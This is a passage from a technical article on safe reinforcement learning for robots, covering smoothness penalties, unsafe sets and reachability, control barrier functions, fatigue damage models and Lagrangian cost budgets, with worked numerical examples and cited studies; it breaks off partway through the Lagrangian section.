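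Limiting command changes does not always reduce performance this much. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), a policy with a basic penalty on command changes violated smoothness limits in 5–8% of time steps. A stronger penalty reduced violations of the command-rate limit to 0.18% for the upper body and 0.31% for the lower body, and the robot followed its target speed about as well as with the basic penalty.

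Smoothing can even improve precision. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) describes a method that trains policies to keep each command close to a prediction made one step earlier. With one common learning algorithm, the method reduced an oscillation score by an average of 43.3% across six simulated tasks. A simulated arm's average distance from its target fell from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres. A hopping robot, which needs rapid changes, earned about 7% less reward, but the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

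### Controller stiffness and command frequency

Jitter also depends on the low-level controller. In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) trained reaching policies in simulation for many combinations of stiffness and damping, then ran them on a real robot arm. Controllers that were both stiff and heavily damped caused the most trouble, usually rapid oscillation. Varying the simulated physics during training did not eliminate it.

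These controllers were stable under smooth commands, so the oscillation came from the interaction between controller and policy. Bronars and colleagues suspect that a stiff, heavily damped controller responds to small deviations with large torques, which push the arm into states the policy rarely encountered in simulation, and that the policy's reactions then make the deviation worse. Testing the controller separately would not have revealed the problem. In fact, the simulator reproduced the arm's response to simple test commands most accurately with stiff, heavily damped settings.

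Sending commands less often gave the joints more time to settle between commands and reduced the oscillation. Across all the controller settings, the share of runs that ended in jitter fell from 21.8% at 100 commands a second to 5.0% at 10. However, a policy that acts ten times a second must wait a tenth of a second between corrections, and in that time a foot moving at 2 metres per second travels 20 centimetres.

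Lower stiffness reduces the torque produced by a jump between setpoints. At 5 newton-metres per radian instead of 50, the jump in the first illustration commands only 5 newton-metres. But a soft controller does not guarantee gentle behavior, because a policy can compensate by moving the setpoint further. Bronars and colleagues trained one policy that held a pose stiffly through a soft controller, and another that yielded to pushes through a stiff one. Restricting setpoints to a narrow range would prevent this compensation but also leave the robot with less torque for a kick or a recovery.

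### Harms that smoother commands prevent

Smoothing works best against damage that the commands cause. Fewer rapid reversals reduce wear on the gears and keep the motors cooler. In *AGILE* (2026), a real humanoid performed the same dance after training with and without a smoothness penalty. Without the penalty, its motors oscillated audibly. In simulation, the penalty also reduced how often joints exceeded their position limits. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) reports that a redesigned penalty made a real robot's movements smooth and energy-efficient.

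The evidence that smoothing makes robots last longer is less direct. Kwak and Hwang link oscillation to wear and shorter component life, but they tested their method only in simulation. They, Xie and colleagues, and Bronars and colleagues all measured how smoothly the robot moved, not how long its gears lasted.

### Penalizing the impact itself

A smooth command can still bring a foot down hard, so several later projects penalize hard landings, as the soccer team did. *QuietWalk* (2026) penalizes the square of a learned estimate of the force under each foot. The penalty starts small so that the humanoid can first learn to walk, then gradually increases. *TactileStep* (2026) penalizes both the peak force at touchdown and how quickly the force rises. It also penalizes exceeding joint ranges and using more than 80% of a motor's maximum torque.

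In *Olaf* (2025), a reward for softer footfalls reduced the real robot's average sound level by 13.5 decibels over a five-minute run, and the robot followed its intended movements almost as well as without the reward. Sound is only an indirect measure of impact, but the feet also landed at lower peak speeds. In *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025), removing rewards for foot height or for avoiding stumbles led to spikes in impact force large enough to endanger the hardware.

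In *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors*, Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues (2025) point out that a simulator can directly enforce limits on torque and joint movement, but not on the force between foot and ground. They therefore trained the policy to respect a force limit by randomly cutting off future reward when the force exceeded it. For a small quadruped, they set the limit at 25 newtons per leg, about the robot's weight. In simulation, the share of time above the limit fell from 0.66% to 0.04%.

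On the real quadruped, the basic policy without the force limit jumped when it reached its target. The high accelerations sometimes overwhelmed the motor electronics and shut the robot down. Policies trained with the limit moved more gently. In one version of the method, the foot's average distance from its target rose from 7.3 to 9.0 centimetres, while in another it stayed at 5.6.

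## Why is it not enough to forbid dangerous states?

An engineer who knows which states are harmful can forbid them directly, for example by requiring a mobile robot to stay a certain distance from a wall. However, the robot may become unable to stop in time while it is still well short of a forbidden state.

The failure set contains the states in which harm has already happened, such as when the robot is touching a wall. The unsafe set contains these states and every state from which no available action can prevent failure. *The region of inevitable collision*, from Steven LaValle's textbook on motion planning, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 kilometres per hour towards a wall two metres away. The vehicle is already in the unsafe set, but it is not in the failure set because it has not hit anything yet. *Inevitable collision states* applies the same idea to moving obstacles,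 so even a stationary robot can be in the unsafe set if something is approaching too fast for the robot to get out of the way.

A rule that forbids only the failure set still lets the robot enter the rest of the unsafe set, from which it will end up breaking the rule whatever it does.

### A braking example

The numbers here are again round figures chosen for illustration. A robot must keep its position $x$ at or below 1 metre. It is at 0.5 metres, moving towards the limit at 1.5 metres per second, and it can brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared. To stop, it needs

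$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{1.5^2}{2 \times 2} = 0.5625 \text{ m}.$$

The robot is 0.5 metres from the limit. Even if it brakes fully now, it will cross the limit at 0.5 metres per second and stop about 6 centimetres beyond it. A check on position alone would not detect a violation until the robot crossed the limit half a second later.

The correct rule for a robot moving towards the limit includes the stopping distance:

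$$x + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le 1.$$

At 0.5 metres, the rule allows a speed of up to 1.41 metres per second. It assumes that braking starts at once. With a delay of 76 milliseconds, as in the 300-dollar quadruped's motors, the robot would travel another 11 centimetres before it began to slow down.

If the floor is slippery and the robot can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, the stopping distance doubles to 1.125 metres, and the highest safe speed at 0.5 metres falls to 1 metre per second. A robot moving at 1.2 metres per second at that distance is safe on the good floor but in the unsafe set on the slippery one. The failure set is the same on both floors, but the unsafe set depends on the braking deceleration $a$, which the engineer may not know.

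The engineer could assume the slippery floor everywhere. The robot would then move about 30% more slowly than necessary at this point on a good floor, and it would still overshoot on an even more slippery floor.

Kiemel and Kröger (2021) addressed the same problem for the joints of a robot arm in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*. An acceleration can keep a joint within its limits until the next decision but make a later violation unavoidable. Their method therefore calculates the range of accelerations that leave at least one permitted choice at every future decision, and the policy chooses within that range.

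In a simulated task that rewarded fast movement, with 240 decisions per second, none of 1,000 runs using the calculated range exceeded a position or speed limit. Setting the reward to zero for violations instead led to at least one violation in 52.7% of runs. A more gradual penalty reduced this to 8.0%, but the arm moved only a little more than half as fast as with the calculated range. The method works because simple, exact formulas connect a joint's position, speed and acceleration. It does not model the forces between the arm and the things it touches.

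### Harmful quantities that the robot cannot measure

Ikemura, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects*, trained a robot arm to pick up and push tofu, which breaks when the stress inside it becomes too high. The real robot has no sensor for this stress, but their simulator can calculate it because it represents the tofu as many small particles, each with its own stress.

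Even with these values, a limit on average stress would not have protected the tofu. A firm grasp across the whole block and a pinch at one corner produced nearly the same average, but the pinch caused a much higher peak, which was likely to do damage. The peak was too erratic to use as a training signal, so Ikemura and colleagues penalized a combination of the average and the median of the highest tenth of the stresses. With this penalty alone, the robot never learned to pick up the tofu, because avoiding contact is an easy way to avoid stress. Training first on a rigid block, or including 20 human demonstrations, solved this problem. The finished policies, which observe the tofu through a depth camera, reduced stress by 36.5% compared with ordinary training. However, the robot still could not check the stress in a real piece of tofu.

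Contact force is easier to measure, and the survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a primary measure of safety in tasks such as insertion and grinding. It recommends limits on the size of the force, how quickly it changes and how much momentum it transfers, with values that depend on the surface and the stage of the task. To apply any of these limits, a robot needs a reliable estimate of the force or force sensors, which many robots lack. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (2025), a simulated arm without force or touch sensing learned to shove an object so hard that it slid to the target.

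Sensors can also miss heat. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a real robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A learned safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72 degrees. With both an infrared and an ordinary colour camera, it did so in all 20 trials. A filter trained with only the colour camera failed 85% of the time. Although the limit was a single number, the colour images contained too little information about whether the wax had reached it.

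In another experiment, Kim and colleagues had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera showed spilled rice clearly, but before a spill, a full bottle looked like an empty one. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the model that used only camera images estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that went on to cause one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, the model made this mistake only once. A robot can therefore recognise the failure set and still lack the information to recognise the unsafe set.

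### Harm that is easy to see but hard to define

Some failures are easy for a person to see in a camera image but very difficult to express as a formula. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) studied a robot arm that had to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The robot cannot see where the sweets are inside the bag. Nakamura and colleagues argue that even if it could, it would be extremely difficult to write a function that describes every spill, or to model how the arm, the soft bag, the sweets and the table affect each other.

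Simple substitutes do not work well either. The sweets spilled when a person controlling the arm pulled the closed end of the bag up sharply. They stayed in when the arm held the same end but moved more slowly from side to side, and when it lifted the bag by the open end. A limit on speed or grip position would forbid some safe movements, and a limit on the bag's height would not address the cause of the spill.

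The same difficulty arises with solid objects. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against collisions would have forbidden much of what the task required. The simulator could define a fallen block by its angle, but the robot had only camera images and its own joint readings.

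Nakamura and colleagues examined a sequence of 28 steps in which red blocks fell. A classifier trained to recognise failure detected it only at the last step, after the blocks had fallen. A learned estimate of the unsafe set detected the danger at step 14, when they began to tip. A rule that waited for a block to fall would have reacted 14 steps later, too late to prevent the failure.

### A boundary that moves

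An engineer may have both the right measurements and the right formula and still find that the safe limit changes while the robot is working. *Footstep Adjustment for Biped Push Recovery on Slippery Surfaces* (2021) derives a simple rule for a two-legged robot. In its simplified model, the foot does not slip as long as

$$|x| < \mu h,$$

where $x$ is the horizontal distance from the foot to the body's centre of mass, $h$ is the height of the centre of mass, and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. For a height of 0.8 metres, reducing $\mu$ from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the permitted distance from 40 centimetres to 8. The robot has to satisfy the condition throughout the step, so the range of safe starting positions and speeds shrinks too.

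Some limits change with the slope of the ground, so no fixed safety margin would cover them. *Towards Terrain-Aware Safe Locomotion for Quadrupedal Robots Using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2026) keeps a quadruped's pitch within 10 degrees of the estimated slope so that its body doesn't hit the ground. The allowed range is therefore −10 to 10 degrees on level ground and 5 to 25 degrees on a 15-degree slope, where the robot may not keep its body level.

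The robot's load and condition also affect its stopping distance. Suppose the robot in the braking example weighs 10 kilograms and its motors can supply 20 newtons of braking force. With a 5-kilogram load, the same force slows it at only 1.33 metres per second squared, and its stopping distance from 1.5 metres per second grows from 0.56 to 0.84 metres. If wear had halved the braking force, the unloaded robot would need 1.125 metres to stop, the same as on the slippery floor.

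The robot can sometimes estimate what has changed. In *Online Friction Coefficient Identification for Legged Robots on Slippery Terrain*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) calculate the friction under a quadruped by finding the value that best explains the robot's recent movement. They report fast and consistent estimates on slippery and non-slippery ground. But the method relies on contact with the ground, so the robot has to step on a slippery patch before it can estimate the friction there.

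### Computing the unsafe set from a model

Control engineers can reply that, given an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings, a computer can work out the unsafe set from the failure set, so nobody needs to list the dangerous situations by hand. The calculated set accounts for stopping distances, and the engineer can recalculate it when the load or the floor changes. It can also come with a mathematical guarantee, which a policy trained with penalties does not have.

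Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does this by working backwards from failure. The engineer first writes a margin function $\ell(s)$, which is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it. For the braking robot, this could be $1 - x$. The computer then looks for a function $V$ that satisfies

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\},$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. The value $V(s)$ is the smallest margin that the robot will have from now on if it acts as well as possible.

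The calculation starts with $V = \ell$ and applies the formula to every state repeatedly until the values stop changing. After one round, $V is also negative in states where every action leads to failure at the next step. After two rounds, it is also negative in states where failure is unavoidable within two steps, and so on. When the calculation finishes, the unsafe set is the set of states where $V$ is negative. For the braking robot at 0.5 metres and 1.5 metres per second, $V$ is about −0.06 metres, the distance by which it will overshoot. The calculation can allow for pushes or gusts of wind by assuming the worst disturbance within stated bounds.

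A control barrier function instead checks a condition at each moment. The engineer supplies a function $h(s)$ that is positive inside a safe region and zero on its boundary. The safety filter then accepts only commands for which

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The value of $h$ may fall, but it has to fall more slowly as it approaches zero, so the robot never crosses the boundary. If a command breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest command that meets it.

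For the braking robot, $h$ can be the distance left after a full stop, $1 - x - v^2/(2a)$. With $\alpha(h) = 2h$ and a speed of 1.2 metres per second, the filter lets the robot accelerate at up to 0.13 metres per second squared when it is at 0 metres, but requires it to brake at 1.53 metres per second squared or more by 0.5 metres.

The simpler choice $h = 1 - x$ does not work here. Its rate of change is $-v$, which does not depend on the current command, so the filter cannot change it by adjusting that command. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to safety filters, makes this point with a similar example and describes finding a large enough safe region as the method's key challenge. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview, covers extensions for limits that the command affects only indirectly and for motors of limited strength. Motor limits can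 leave a filter with no acceptable command. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, by Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), derives tests for when this can happen, but only for linear systems.

### Why contact makes the calculation hard

Both methods need a formula for safety, a model of how the robot moves, and knowledge of its current state. The Skittles bag has no such formula or model, and the colour camera above the wax does not measure the state. When all three are available, the remaining difficulty for reachability is computation. The standard method stores $V$ on a grid that covers every combination of values of the state variables, so the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables.

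*Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) reports how quickly a workstation graphics card can do this calculation. A problem with four state variables took 16 milliseconds with 31 grid points for each variable, or about 920,000 cells. With 51 points each, it took 0.22 seconds, too long for a robot that needs an answer 30 times a second. The Open Ant's eight joints have eight angles and eight speeds, so a grid with 31 points for each would have about $7 \times 10^{23}$ cells, even without the position, tilt or motion of the body.

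For small problems, the speed is an advance because it lets a robot recompute the unsafe set many times a second. Engineers have usually computed this set once, over minutes or hours, and it becomes outdated when the friction, terrain or load changes. A robot that keeps recomputing it can keep it current if it has up-to-date estimates of these quantities. Weekly and Bayen tested repeated recomputation in a simulated fleet of firefighting quadcopters but left the comparison with a precomputed safety filter to future work.

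Contact complicates this further because the dynamics change abruptly when a foot lands. If each of a quadruped's four feet can be in the air, gripping the floor or sliding, there are 81 combinations, each with its own equations of motion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (Borquez, Peng and Bansal, 2026) extends reachability to systems that switch between such modes and tests the method on a real quadruped. An engineer still has to describe the modes and what happens at each switch, and the grid still grows with the number of continuous variables.

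Neural networks can approximate $V$ without a grid, but the learned approximation is harder to certify than a grid calculation. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng and Sahin, 2026) reports accurate results on problems with up to 80 dimensions.

Engineers can also make the problem smaller by filtering simpler commands. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a learned filter that adjusts only a humanoid's forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turning, and leaves the joints to the walking controller. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024) likewise uses a learned filter to override a quadruped's controller when necessary, and adapts the filter to new surroundings. A filter on walking speed and direction can steer a robot away from an obstacle, but it cannot directly control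 how hard each foot lands or how much torque reaches a knee.

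## Why can wear not be capped moment by moment?

An action limit or a state limit applies to only one moment at a time. Wear builds up over thousands or millions of moments, each of which does so little damage that it would fall within almost any limit.

The best-understood kind of wear is fatigue, in which repeated loads crack a part even though no single load is large enough to break it. A crack starts at a weak point, such as a hole or a sharp corner, and grows slightly each time the load rises and falls (a load cycle). Eventually the part snaps, often without visible warning. Unlike the heat in the Open Ant's motors, a crack does not go away when the robot rests. Abrasion also accumulates, but it follows different laws.

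### Miner's rule

Engineers can test how many cycles a part survives at each level of load. Let $N_i$ be that number for load level $i$, and $n_i$ the number of cycles the part has already undergone at that level. Miner's rule, which Arvid Palmgren proposed in 1924 and Milton Miner popularized in 1945, adds up the fractions of life used:

$$D = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N_i}.$$

A new part has $D = 0$, and engineers expect it to fail when $D$ is near 1. The rule is an approximation that ignores the order of the loads, which can affect when a part fails. Apparently identical parts can also last for very different amounts of use.

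Suppose, using invented numbers, a gear survives 1,000,000 cycles at 5 newton-metres and its life falls with the cube of the torque. Doubling the torque then divides its life by eight, to 125,000 cycles. Three policies use this gear, and an engineer considers capping the torque at 7 newton-metres.

| Policy | Load cycles per hour | Damage per hour | Hours until $D = 1$ | Under a 7 N m cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
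| A, smooth | 1,000 at 5 N m | 0.0010 | 1,000 | Permitted |
| B, jittery | 36,000 at 5 N m | 0.0360 | 28 | Permitted |
| C, smooth with peaks | 1,000 at 5 N m and 200 at 10 N m | 0.0026 | 385 | Forbidden |

The cap permits the policy that ruins the gear in just over a day and forbids one that lasts almost 14 times as long. Lowering the cap does not help much, because making B last as long as C would require a torque cap of about 2.1 newton-metres, which would also rule out A.

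A separate limit on rapid reversals would rule out B. But a policy that took 5,000 ordinary steps an hour at 7 newton-metres would satisfy both limits and still wear out the gear in about 73 hours, because neither limit accounts for the total number of steps.

### How realistic is the cube?

Harmonic Drive (2019), a maker of compact gears for robots and other machines, uses a cube in its own formula for expected life:

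$$L = L_n \cdot \frac{n_N}{n} \cdot \left(\frac{T_N}{T}\right)^3.$$

Here $T$ is the average torque, $n$ is the average input speed, $T_N$ and $n_N$ are their rated values, and $L_n$ is the life at those values. To get $T$, the company averages the cubed torque, weighted by speed and time, and takes the cube root, so high loads count for more. The formula describes the life of a bearing inside the gear.

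The exponent differs between parts, and it can change which policy is worse. *Damage-mitigating control of mechanical structures* (Tangirala, Ray and Carpino, 1995) lists fatigue data for a common steel that imply an exponent of about 9 when the steel bends elastically. With that exponent, policy C would break the part in less than 10 hours, sooner than B. To rank policies by their wear, an engineer therefore needs to know which part will fail first and how its life depends on load.

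Harmonic Drive also sets separate limits for a gear's average torque, its repeated peaks and its momentary peaks, such as those in emergency stops. It restricts the number of momentary peaks as well. In its worked example, the gear can withstand a momentary peak of 1,180 newton-metres, but may undergo only 1,190 emergency stops at 500 newton-metres if each lasts 0.15 seconds.

A cap on torque alone could prevent fatigue if the material had a fatigue limit, a load below which it never fails. Engineers have traditionally assumed that some steels have such a limit, but tests with very large numbers of cycles have cast doubt on this. A cap low enough to stay below the limit could also keep the robot from doing its job.

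### Adding damage to the state

There is a good objection to all this. Accumulated damage affects what the robot can do next, so it belongs in the robot's state. The computer can then update the damage at every step,

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + \Delta D_t,$$

where $\Delta D_t$ is the damage done in that step, and require $D_t \le 1$. This is an ordinary state limit, and the robot can check it moment by moment.

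Control engineers had this idea long before reinforcement learning researchers did. *Damage-Mitigating Control of Space Propulsion Systems for High Performance and Extended Life* (Ray and Wu, 1994) added damage variables to the model of a reusable rocket engine, then planned the engine's thrust in simulation under limits on both the damage rate and the total damage.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, worked out a general version for reinforcement learning. They add the remaining budget $z_t$ to the state. It starts at the full budget $d$ and changes according to

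$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma},$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at that step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for costs. Costs are never negative, so once a run has exceeded its budget it can never get back within it. Requiring the final total to stay within budget is therefore the same as requiring $z_t \ge 0$ at every step. The learning algorithm enforces this by replacing the ordinary reward with a very large penalty whenever $z_t$ is negative. In a system without randomness, Sootla and colleagues show that the problem with an infinite penalty has the same best policies as the original constrained problem. In a random one, the aim is for every run to stay within budget, which is stricter than the usual CMDP requirement that the average run does.

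For wear, $\gamma$ should be 1, because a load cycle next year damages the gears as much as the same cycle today. The variable $z_t$ is then the remaining life. The best policy generally depends on it, so the robot might accept a hard landing when its gears are new but not when they are nearly worn out.

The objection is mathematically correct, because a constraint on wear can be a state limit as long as the state includes the load history. But the robot needs a value for $D$, and sensors rarely provide one. A fatigue crack may hardly affect a joint's movement until shortly before the joint breaks. A real robot would also have to estimate the joint-health values that Zhang and colleagues set in simulation.

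A robot can instead calculate damage from its recorded loads, but the result depends on how damaged the part was at the start. Tangirala and colleagues treat the initial damage of a steel specimen as random, because it depends on machining, heat treatment and notch size. Parts can differ widely. Harmonic Drive estimates that a tenth of its gears fail within about a fifth of the average life. A limit set at the average life would therefore come too late for many gears, and one set early enough to protect nine out of ten would retire most of them early.

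A single damage number $D$ may also not be enough to track wear. Real loads are irregular, so engineers break them down into cycles with a procedure called rainflow counting. It can pair a peak with a much earlier trough, with many smaller cycles in between. To calculate damage as it happens, the robot therefore has to store the unfinished cycles as well as $D$, separately for each place where a part might crack.

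### Spending the remaining life

Even with a perfect damage sensor, the limit $D \le 1$ would not restrict how quickly the robot uses up its parts. Policy B satisfies the limit for 28 hours, and after that the robot can only keep satisfying it by no longer loading the gear.

Training makes this worse. A 20-second run under policy B contains 200 load cycles and raises $D$ by only 0.0002, so if every simulated run starts with a new gear, the limit never affects what the robot learns. Maximizing reward over the gear's whole life would favor policies that avoid needless wear, but 1,000 hours at 40 commands a second is 144 million steps, and discounting reduces the value of rewards that far ahead to almost zero.

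The engineer can instead decide how long the robot should last and spread the allowed damage over that time. A target of 1,000 hours allows damage of 0.001 per hour, which policy A just meets, while a target of 385 hours also allows policy C.

Tangirala and colleagues tested a limit on the damage rate with real steel. Their apparatus had two masses on flexible beams, and a shaker moved one back and forth about six times a second. The other swung in response and gradually cracked a specimen weakened by a drilled hole. A computer planned the shaker's motion to follow a desired path, with or without a limit on the modelled damage rate.

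The three specimens tested without the limit lasted 3,767 cycles on average, and the three tested with it lasted 12,434. The model had predicted 3,639 and 11,814. Most of the damage came from a component of the motion at about 18 hertz, which made the second mass resonate. Removing that component completely would have harmed performance too much, so the planner greatly reduced it and slightly increased others, which changed the path very little.

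This moment-by-moment limit more than tripled the life of the steel. It worked because the number of cycles was fixed, so the planner could reduce the damage only by making each cycle gentler. A learned policy can also choose how many cycles to make. In the gear example, a 10 newton-metre peak in C does eight times as much damage as one of B's cycles. If both last a tenth of a second, a cap on the damage rate that just permits B will still forbid C. To rank B and C correctly, the limit has to apply to damage averaged over a longer period, such as an hour.

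### Learning to make a tool last

Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Prolonging Tool Life*, put the tool's remaining life into the reward instead of setting a limit. They trained a simulated robot arm to push a two-kilogram cylinder across a carpet and to open a door by pressing down the handle and pulling. The arm used general-purpose tools with no obvious correct grip or contact point.

After each attempt, the computer estimates how much of the tool's life the attempt used. Finite element analysis divides the tool into many small pieces and calculates the stress in each from the recorded forces. Rainflow counting turns each stress history into cycles, and Miner's rule adds up the damage $D_i$ to each piece $i$. The remaining life is

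$$\eta = \min_i \left(\frac{1}{D_i} - 1\right),$$

the number of further times the tool could do the same thing before its weakest piece failed. If one push uses a thousandth of that piece's life, the tool can make another 999.

The robot gets a reward for long tool life only if it completes the task. Otherwise, it could preserve the tool indefinitely by not using it. Nobody knows in advance what a good value of $\eta$ is for a new tool, so the algorithm compares each value with those from up to 500 recent successes:

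$$R_{\text{life}} = \frac{\eta - \eta_{\text{low}}}{\eta_{\text{high}} - \eta_{\text{low}}}.$$

The bounds follow the 5th and 95th percentiles and change gradually. The algorithm also credits part of this reward to earlier steps, because the robot chooses the contact point long before the final damage estimate. When a fixed formula replaced the adaptive one, the robot's learned behavior extended tool life less for all four tools.

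In simulation, the method made tools last 1.33 to 8.01 times as long in the pushing task as training for the task alone did. The two tools in the door task lasted 4.61 and 6.49 times as long. The robot learned to use the stronger parts of each tool and moved the cylinder about as accurately as before.

Wu and colleagues then ran the policies on a real arm until the tools broke. They used 3D-printed plastic tools with small notches to speed up failure, and tested three for each combination of method, task and shape.

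| Task and tool | Uses before failure, task reward only | Uses before failure, with life reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing, tool 1 | 844 | 1,682 |
| Pushing, tool 2 | 281 | More than 900 |
| Door, tool 1 | 611 | More than 1,900 |
| Door, tool 2 | 522 | 824 |

"More than" in the table means that the researchers stopped at a preset maximum with the tool still intact. In the pushing task, the tools that broke did so close to the point the simulation had predicted. The simulation was less accurate about the size of the gain, which for the second tool in the door task was about 1.6 times on the real arm, compared with 6.49 in simulation.

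These results are good because the researchers counted actual breakages. But the policy has no information about how worn its tool is. It observes the positions of the arm and the object, or of the handle and the door, so it uses a nearly broken tool the same way as a new one. Suppose a tool has two equally strong contact areas. A robot that tracked the damage could alternate between them and roughly double the tool's life, while a fixed policy might wear out one and leave the other untouched. Wu and colleagues suggest switching between policies as damage accumulates, but their stress estimates are available only in simulation.

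### Are the usual proxies for wear any good?

Most projects penalize an easily calculated proxy that they expect to rise with wear, which is simpler than using a damage model. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) penalizes large commands and abrupt changes in commands, and it also penalizes changes in joint speed to reduce mechanical stress and vibration. *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (2024) penalizes squared joint torque to prevent motor damage and save energy. Other projects penalize mechanical power, torque peaks or jerk, which strictly means how quickly acceleration changes.

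These proxies can disagree about the same policy. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to move more smoothly. In their main run, mechanical power fell by 43% and overall joint speed by 35%, but overall torque rose by 6%. A penalty on power would favour the new policy, and a penalty on torque would favour the old one. As a rough guide, Harmonic Drive's formula implies that 6% more torque shortens a gear's life by 16% and 35% less speed lengthens it by 54%, for a net gain of 29%. But the new policy concentrated its movement in fewer joints, so some gears could wear out faster even if the average gear lasted longer. The main run also overstates the typical improvement in smoothness. Joint acceleration fell by 59.5% in that run, but when Fu and colleagues repeated the training from scratch three times, it fell by only 7.2%, a drop that could be chance.

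To compare a proxy with modelled damage, Wu and colleagues trained another policy to minimize the torque at the end of the arm. It extended the estimated life of three of the four tools but did badly on the fourth. On some tools, the contact points that needed the least torque at the arm put the most stress on a weak part of the tool.

In *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) taught a one-legged, 12-kilogram hopping robot to do a front flip. Without a penalty on the load that impacts put on its gears, a gear in the ankle fractured on the second trial. With the penalty, the robot went through eight trials without a mechanical failure. The penalty resembles the one that protected the soccer robot's knees, but Kang and colleagues calculated the load for each motor separately, because the ankle's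 linkage can redirect force from one motor to another and reducing the impact at the foot would not have been enough. A gear that breaks on the second trial has failed from overload, so this experiment supports penalizing torque peaks but provides little evidence about slow wear.

Direct comparisons of jerk, power or command size with measured wear are hard to find. *GROOVE* (2026) measures its proxies on a real robot arm. Its method reduced jerk at the tool by 16% for translation and 19% for rotation, and made the motor currents change 29% more slowly, though an estimate over full trials showed no clear change in jerk. These results don't show how much longer the gears would last.

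On ordinary hardware, such a test would take about 4,800 hours per policy to produce ten failures, at the rate Ahn and colleagues' robots broke motors. Tangirala and colleagues shortened their test by drilling a hole in the steel, and Wu and colleagues by notching their tools. Plastic gears could shorten a test of a robot joint, but plastic and steel have different exponents, so the policy that does less damage to one may do more to the other.

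## How does a robot learn to keep a cost within its budget?

Suppose an engineer has chosen a cost, such as motor power or estimated gear damage, and a budget for it. The simplest way to keep the robot within that budget is to subtract the cost, multiplied by a fixed weight $\alpha$, from the reward, train the robot, and measure the cost of the trained policy. If the cost is too high or too low, the engineer changes $\alpha$ and trains again.

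### Why a fixed weight is hard to choose

A modest change in the weight on the cost can completely change the robot's behaviour. Achiam and colleagues rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and assigned a cost to leaving a narrower safe region. With a weight of 1, the robot incurred very high costs. With a weight of 5, it kept the cost down but never learned to earn any reward.

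Such jumps can happen when the cost is proportional to speed. If a robot earns a reward of $v$ for walking at speed $v$, and a cost of $kv$ is subtracted with weight $\alpha$, it receives $(1 - \alpha k)v$ in total. The best policy is to run as fast as possible when $\alpha$ is below $1/k$ and to stand still when $\alpha$ is above it. No weight makes a moderate speed the single best choice. Real costs are not exactly proportional to speed, but the closer they are, the narrower the range of weights that produce a moderate speed.

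Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, tried nine weights on energy use for a simulated humanoid 70 centimetres tall. Small weights saved little energy, large ones made the robot fall often, and none gave a satisfactory balance. Each attempt was slow, because a training run took about four hours to converge.

### Adjusting the weight during training

The Lagrangian method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, replaces the fixed weight with a multiplier $\lambda$ that changes during training. Let $J_R$ be the policy's expected total reward, $J_C$ its expected total cost and $d$ the budget. The original problem is to maximize $J_R$ while keeping $J_C \le d$. The method combines the two in one objective:

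$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximize $L$ and adjusts $\lambda$ to minimize it. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, so increasing $\lambda$ can reduce $L$ without limit. If the policy is within budget, the smallest value of $L$ is $J_R$. A policy that maximizes $L$ against the worst possible $\lambda$ therefore solves the original problem.

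To improve the policy, the algorithm needs to predict the consequences of each action. It learns two value functions, also known as critics:

$$Q_r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

These are the future reward and future cost that the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its current policy afterwards. The policy then shifts towards actions with a high value of

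$$Q_r(s,a) - \lambda\,Q_c(s,a).$$

Keeping the two functions separate helps because $\lambda$ keeps changing. A single function trained on $r - \lambda c$ would be out of date after every change, but the algorithm can immediately recombine two separate functions with the new $\lambda$.

The last step in each round updates the multiplier:

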